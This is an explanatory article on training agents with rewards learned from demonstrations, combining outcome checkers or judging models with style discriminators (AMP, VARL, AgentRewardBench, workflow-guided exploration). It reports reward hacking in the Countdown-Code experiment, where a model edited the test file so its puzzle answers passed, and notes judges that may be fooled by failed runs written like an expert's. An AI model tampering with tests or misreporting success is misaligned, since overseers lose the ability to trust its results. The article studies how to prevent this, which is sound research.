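The total weight never increases. Let A be the weight of the rules that accept both the learner's answer and the demonstrator's, and B the weight of those that accept only the demonstrator's. The learner chose the answer with the most weight, so the rules that accept it weigh at least A + B. The rules counted in B don't accept that answer, so they add another B, and the total before the update was at least A + 2B. After the update, it is exactly A + 2B.

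The true rule always accepts the demonstrator's answer, so the learner never discards it, and its weight doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After k mistakes, the true rule's weight is 2^k, which can't exceed the starting total of |R|. The learner therefore makes at most log₂|R| mistakes. With 1,024 rules, it makes at most 10 mistakes, no matter how many questions it answers.

In the shop, a whole run can count as one answer, and the two possible rules might be "two units by any route" and "two units by searching". If every demonstrator searches, the learner never discards either rule. It chooses a search run that orders two units, because both rules accept it, and so keeps the experts' manner without determining whether it matters. In a shop without a search bar, only the first rule accepts any run, so the learner would order two units through the menus. But the guarantee doesn't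 extend to that shop, because it covers only the kind of question the learner trained on.

The scheme also assumes that the learner can carry out whatever answer it selects. An agent that often makes mistakes when searching might succeed more often through the menus, but the scheme would still select a search run. If the demonstrations are sometimes wrong, the guaranteed shortfall can shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1/√m.

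The largest practical obstacle is the size of R. Joshi and colleagues suggest treating R as the set of all rewards that a given neural network could represent. For a network with a billion 32-bit parameters, log₂|R| can reach 32 billion, so the guarantee would require billions of demonstrations. A developer would need a much smaller set of candidate rules, such as short programs, and the true rule would have to be among them.

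## What if outcome and manner are scored separately?

If a task checker scores the outcome, a reward learned from demonstrations only has to score the manner. The developer still has to combine the two scores, and some combinations reward a failed run in the experts' style more than a successful run that takes a different approach. Where no checker exists, a model has to judge the outcome instead, and its mistakes can also cause the failed run to score higher.

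### A task reward and a style reward

Animators want a simulated character to reach its target and to move like a person on the way. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP* (short for Adversarial Motion Priors), gave each aim its own reward:

r = w_task × r_task + w_style × r_style.

The developer writes the task reward by hand, for example as progress towards a target. The style reward comes from a discriminator that learns, as in GAIL, to distinguish recorded motion from the character's. Its score d approaches 1 for recorded motion and −1 for the character's motion. The style reward is 1 − 0.25(d − 1)², with a minimum of 0.

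The discriminator receives joint angles, speeds and the positions of the hands and feet relative to the body. It receives nothing about the target, so it can't learn to give higher scores for approaching the same targets as the recorded actors. The same recordings can therefore serve several tasks, including some that no actor performed. In one task, a humanoid learned to walk up to a target and punch it.

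Peng and colleagues set both weights to 0.5 for every task. Equal weights can fail when the recorded style doesn't suit the task, as Wen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*. They trained a humanoid robot in simulation to cross stairs and stepping stones, using motion recorded on flat ground. With half the weight on style, the robot imitated the recordings well but failed at the task.

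Their own method replaces the fixed weights with a limit on how much task performance style may cost. The agent maximises the style reward subject to

task value ≥ α × best task value so far,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. The robot first trains on the task reward alone, which sets the initial benchmark, and the benchmark rises whenever the robot beats it. If performance drops below the limit, the program shifts weight from style to the task. If performance is above the limit, the program shifts weight back.

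In a test with a robot arm, the quickest path to the goal was direct, but the demonstrations followed a wavy one. With α at 1.0 the arm did not imitate the demonstrations, at 0.9 it adopted some of their style, and at 0.8 it followed them fully while still meeting the limit. Across six tasks, the method kept task rewards close to those from training on the task alone, and it imitated the demonstrations better than any other method that could do the tasks.

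The limit applies to average performance, so it doesn't fix the ranking of individual runs. If the best shop agent orders correctly in 95% of runs and α is 0.9, training may reduce that rate to as low as 85.5% to improve style. Wen and colleagues add that their method doesn't distinguish useful features of a demonstration from harmful ones.

### Correctness multiplied by style

Damani and colleagues combine the scores by multiplication. Their method, VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), gives an answer y the reward

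R = C × D(φ(y)).

C is 1 if the answer passes the checker and 0 otherwise. D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a demonstrator wrote the answer. The feature map φ determines what the discriminator sees, which could be the whole answer, one part of it or a summary.

The discriminator trains on demonstrations and the model's answers that pass the checker. Comparing successful demonstrations with successful attempts made the reward worse in Żołna and colleagues' robot experiments, but in VARL the checker already scores success, so the discriminator can learn manner. Irrelevant details can still mislead the discriminator, so the developer uses φ to hide them from it.

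It also matters that D, the style score, is always between 0 and 1. The average reward equals the pass rate multiplied by the average style score of the passing answers, so if that average score were negative, passing more often would lower the reward. In the shop example where the agent used the search bar in 20% of runs, the log-ratio reward for a menu run was −2.77. Multiplying that reward by C would give a successful menu run −2.77 and every failure 0, so the agent would get a higher reward by failing. With D as the style score, the successful menu run gets 0.06.

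Suppose a failed search run has a style score of 0.9 and a successful menu run has one of 0.1. The table compares adding the scores with multiplying them:

| Reward | Failed run, style 0.9 | Successful run, style 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Success + style | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Success + 2 × style | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Success × style | 0 | 0.1 |
| Success × 2 × style | 0 | 0.2 |

If the outcome and style scores are added, doubling the weight on style puts the failed run ahead. For these two runs, the order changes when the weight passes 1.25. If the scores are multiplied, no positive weight can put the failed run ahead.

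An additive reward can also score a failed run above a successful one even if nobody raises the weight on style. If a discriminator scores every page of a 20-page order and the checker gives one point at the end for success, the failed run totals 18 and the successful run 3. To prevent this, the developer would have to average the style scores or reduce their weight.

Multiplying the scores ranks every success above every failure, but GRPO may still discourage a success in an unusual style. Suppose a group contains a successful search run scoring 0.9, a successful menu run scoring 0.1 and two failures scoring 0. The average is 0.25, so the menu run is 0.15 below it and training makes that run less likely. That is fine if the buyer cares about the route. If the buyer only cares how the agent words a message to the seller, the developer could use φ to pass only that message to the discriminator.

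### Smaller repairs and more varied stories

Damani and colleagues tested VARL on repairing Python programs from programming competitions, using 22,000 human repairs as demonstrations. Unit tests served as the checker. The discriminator saw the problem, the faulty program and the proposed repair, but not the model's reasoning. The researchers measured edit size as the number of tokens inserted or deleted, because people usually change little when they fix a bug.

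VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, and its edits closely matched the human repairs in size. A model trained on the unit tests alone reached similar accuracy but tended to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. Fine-tuning on the human repairs kept edits small but did little to improve accuracy.

The discriminator's reward alone also kept edits small without improving accuracy. This is direct evidence that a reward for resembling demonstrations can teach the manner of a task without teaching its goal. Damani and colleagues suggest that small edits are easy to see in a demonstration, whereas correctness is only implicit. Detecting correctness would have required the discriminator to infer what each program does.

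In one example, a faulty program used the wrong operator for powers and stored the result of a sorting command that returns nothing. The fine-tuned model corrected the operator but missed the sorting error. The model trained on unit tests alone replaced the whole program and still got it wrong, while VARL fixed both faults and left most of the code as it was.

No program could check the outcome of story writing, so a language model compared each story with a human one, and its preference served as C. In the final evaluation, which used a different, stronger model, VARL raised the share of comparisons won against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on C alone won slightly more often, but over half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of the human stories. About 30% were also overwritten, which almost never happened with the other methods.

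The story experiment also tested the feature map. When the discriminator read full stories, it relied heavily on their length. The model's stories then swung between long and short during training, and the judge preferred them less often. Training was steadier and rewards were higher when another model summarised each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality, and the discriminator read only the summary. Length then had less influence, but probably still some, because the summaries could mention that a story was wordy.

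### When imitation protects the goal

A checker can also be wrong, and a reward for resembling the demonstrators may help when it is. Damani and colleagues tested this on Countdown-Code, where a model can pass the test for its number puzzle by editing the test file. During training, any pass earned the reward, even if the model had tampered with the test.

With the flawed checker alone, the model soon stopped doing the arithmetic and changed the test instead. KL penalties didn't prevent this. The tampering rate stayed above 96% at all three settings tried, including no penalty. With VARL, the tampering rate was 1% and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as with a sound checker. The discriminator alone also led to little tampering but didn't meaningfully improve accuracy, whereas the much larger judges in Reinforced Adversarial Learning did.

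A KL penalty compares the model with its starting point one token at a time, and a tampered submission can reuse most of the tokens of an honest one. VARL's discriminator scores the whole submission, so one suspicious change can bring the score close to 0. Tampering rose briefly about 30 steps into training and then fell. The researchers suspect it fell because tampering had become common enough for the discriminator to recognise it as the model's work.

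It was important to multiply the outcome and style scores rather than add them. Suppose a tampered submission and an honest solution both get an outcome score of 1, with style scores of 0.02 and 0.5. Addition gives them 1.02 and 1.5, while an honest failure with a style score of 0.5 gets only 0.5. A model that can't yet solve the puzzle would therefore get about twice the reward by tampering as by failing honestly. Multiplication gives the tampered submission 0.02, the honest solution 0.5 and the honest failure 0, so tampering gains almost nothing. In the experiments, addition did much worse than multiplication on Countdown-Code but about as well on program repair, which had no comparable exploit.

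The protection depends on how often the demonstrators tampered with the test. The model o4-mini, which produced the demonstrations, did so in about 10% of them. If the trained model tampers in 96% of its passing submissions, an ideal discriminator gives a tampered submission a score of 0.10/(0.10 + 0.96), or 0.09. If the trained model tampers in only 1%, the score is 0.91, because tampering is then more typical of the demonstrators than of the model. An ideal discriminator would thus push a 1% rate up towards 10%. The observed rate of 1% is lower than this predicts, perhaps because a model that rarely tampers produces few tampered submissions for training to reinforce. The same method could encourage tampering if the demonstrators usually tampered.

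### Judges in place of checkers

All these methods need a score for the outcome. When no program can compute one, developers usually use a judging model, as in the live stage of UI-Venus-1.5's training.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 judges with expert labels on 1,302 web trajectories. The best judge had a precision of 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it accepted were failures. Some judges missed details of the request. In one case, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal, and the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it when the agent had stopped after putting it in the basket.

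The hand-written checkers that came with the benchmarks had higher precision (83.8%) but accepted only 55.9% of the successful runs. One checker required the answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park correctly. A checker like this scores manner as well as outcome, and an agent trained with it would lose reward for a harmless difference in wording.

Judges have improved since then, mostly by becoming stricter. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that language models judging agent trajectories had a precision of 77–89% but accepted only 35–65% of the successful ones. They were also poor at detecting side effects, such as an extra item in the order.

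*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) describes a judge for web tasks that scores outcome and process separately. The judge writes criteria from the task alone, before seeing the trajectory, and then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned. The outcome score is 1 if a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but meets a login page it can't pass gets full marks for process and 0 for outcome. Since the criteria come from the task, the process score needs no demonstrations and doesn't measure how closely the agent imitates a demonstrator.

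This judge wrongly accepted 1% of failed runs on one set of human-labelled trajectories and 8% on another, compared with 22–60% for two older judges in their original form. It rejected nearly a third of the successful runs on both sets. When successes are rare, even a low rate of false acceptance can mean that many of the accepted runs are failures. On the set with the 8% rate, the reported figures imply that only about 61% of accepted runs had succeeded. The same problem would arise with an agent early in training, which fails most of the time.

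Some of the measured error comes from disagreement about what counts as success. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 trajectories that the AgentRewardBench experts had labelled successful and, using their own guidelines, judged 8 to be failures.

### How a judge's mistakes affect the ranking

Multiplying the style score by a judge's verdict keeps successes ranked above failures only if the judge rarely accepts failures. In the same two runs, the failure has a style score of 0.9 and the success has 0.1. The failure's average reward is therefore 0.9 times the rate at which the judge accepts failures, and the success's is 0.1 times the rate at which it accepts successes. The table applies this to Rosset and colleagues' judge and to two judges that *VeriCUA* tested on OSWorld desktop tasks. One read only the recorded trajectory, and the other went back into the application to check.

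| Judge | Failures accepted (%) | Successes accepted (%) | Average reward, failed run | Average reward, successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Rosset and colleagues, first set | 1 | 68 | 0.009 | 0.068 |
| Rosset and colleagues, second set | 8 | 69 | 0.072 | 0.069 |
| VeriCUA, checking the application | 13.9 | 71.3 | 0.125 | 0.071 |
| Judge reading the trajectory only | 27.9 | 75.0 | 0.251 | 0.075 |

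The success is clearly ahead only with the perfect checker and the judge that accepts 1% of failures. Adding the scores would do worse, because the success would come out ahead only if the judge's two acceptance rates differed by more than 80 percentage points, and none of these judges has a gap that large.

A developer could limit how much style affects the multiplied reward. If the style factor ran from 0.5 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, the two runs would have factors of 0.95 and 0.55, and the successful menu run would score higher with every judge in the table. It would also score above the average in the earlier GRPO group, so training would reinforce it. However, the agent would have less incentive to adopt the experts' style, and a tampered submission like those in Countdown-Code would earn at least 0.5 whenever it passed the checker. This follows from the arithmetic, and Damani and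 colleagues didn't test it.

These calculations assume that a judge's mistakes are unrelated to manner, which is probably too optimistic. When Sun and colleagues hid the agent's written thoughts and actions from the judges, 22.7% of verdicts changed, compared with only 5–7% when they changed the choice of screenshots. A judge that relies so much on the agent's account may be easier to fool with a failed run that reads like an expert's.

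Judges are even less reliable on manner. Sun and colleagues also had them rate successful runs for efficiency and intent, as the human annotators had done. The best judge agreed with the annotators on success nearly 90% of the time, but no judge averaged more than 63.5% on the efficiency and intent ratings, using a score that weights each rating level equally. Judges gave almost every run the top rating for intent. Demonstrations may therefore still provide useful information about manner even where a judge can score the outcome.

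Cost is another obstacle. The most accurate judge in that study cost about $100 for 1,019 trajectories, so a million verdicts during training would cost nearly $100,000. The researchers trained an open model that was 30 to 60 times cheaper than the leading judges and reached 85.6% accuracy, compared with 89.7% for the best judge.

The most important measure of a judge is whether agents trained on its verdicts complete more tasks. *SeekJudge* (2026) reports that its judge matched or beat hand-written checkers as a training reward, measured by success on test tasks. People also reviewed the runs on which a judge and a checker disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict, and they sided with the judge more often. An imperfect judge can evidently be good enough to train on, at least where the checkers are also flawed. SeekJudge's reward had no style term, so the result doesn't show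 how well a judge would protect the ranking in a method like VARL.

### Demonstrations as a guide to the search

Demonstrations can also help without being part of the reward. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) used them in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* to find the first successes an agent needs before it can learn from a checker.

Their program turns each demonstration into workflows, which are sequences of loosely described steps. "Click the result for the blue mug" could become "click any link" or "click something near the product's name". The method then works as follows:

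1. An exploring policy picks a workflow and takes random actions that fit each step.
2. The checker gives the attempt +1 if it completed the task and −1 if it did not.
3. The exploring policy learns which workflows tend to succeed, and the program stores the successful attempts.
4. A neural network learns from the stored successes and from its own attempts, which the checker scores in the same way.

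The network never trains on the demonstrations themselves. In the shop, a run that uses search but orders three units earns −1, however closely it follows the experts, while a run that uses the menu and orders two units earns +1.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with the usual approach of cloning the demonstrations and then applying reinforcement learning. On several of the hardest tasks, their method did better with 10 demonstrations than the usual approach with 1,000. The cloned agents tended to press "Submit" too early, probably because every demonstration contained that click, while the clicks before it varied. On a copy of an airline's booking page, a random agent had less than one chance in 10²⁰ of earning any reward. An agent trained with their method and a single demonstration earned an average of 0.97 out of 1, compared with 0.57 for an earlier system that used about 80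 demonstrations.

Demonstrations still affect which successes the agent finds. If every workflow begins with typing into a search bar, the exploring policy will rarely discover the menus, and in a shop without a search bar it may find no successes at all. But if the network finds the menu route during its own attempts, it earns the full reward, and the program stores that run with the other successes. In one test, where agents trained on ticking up to three boxes and then had to tick more, the new method succeeded 64% of the time, the same as cloning followed by reinforcement learning.
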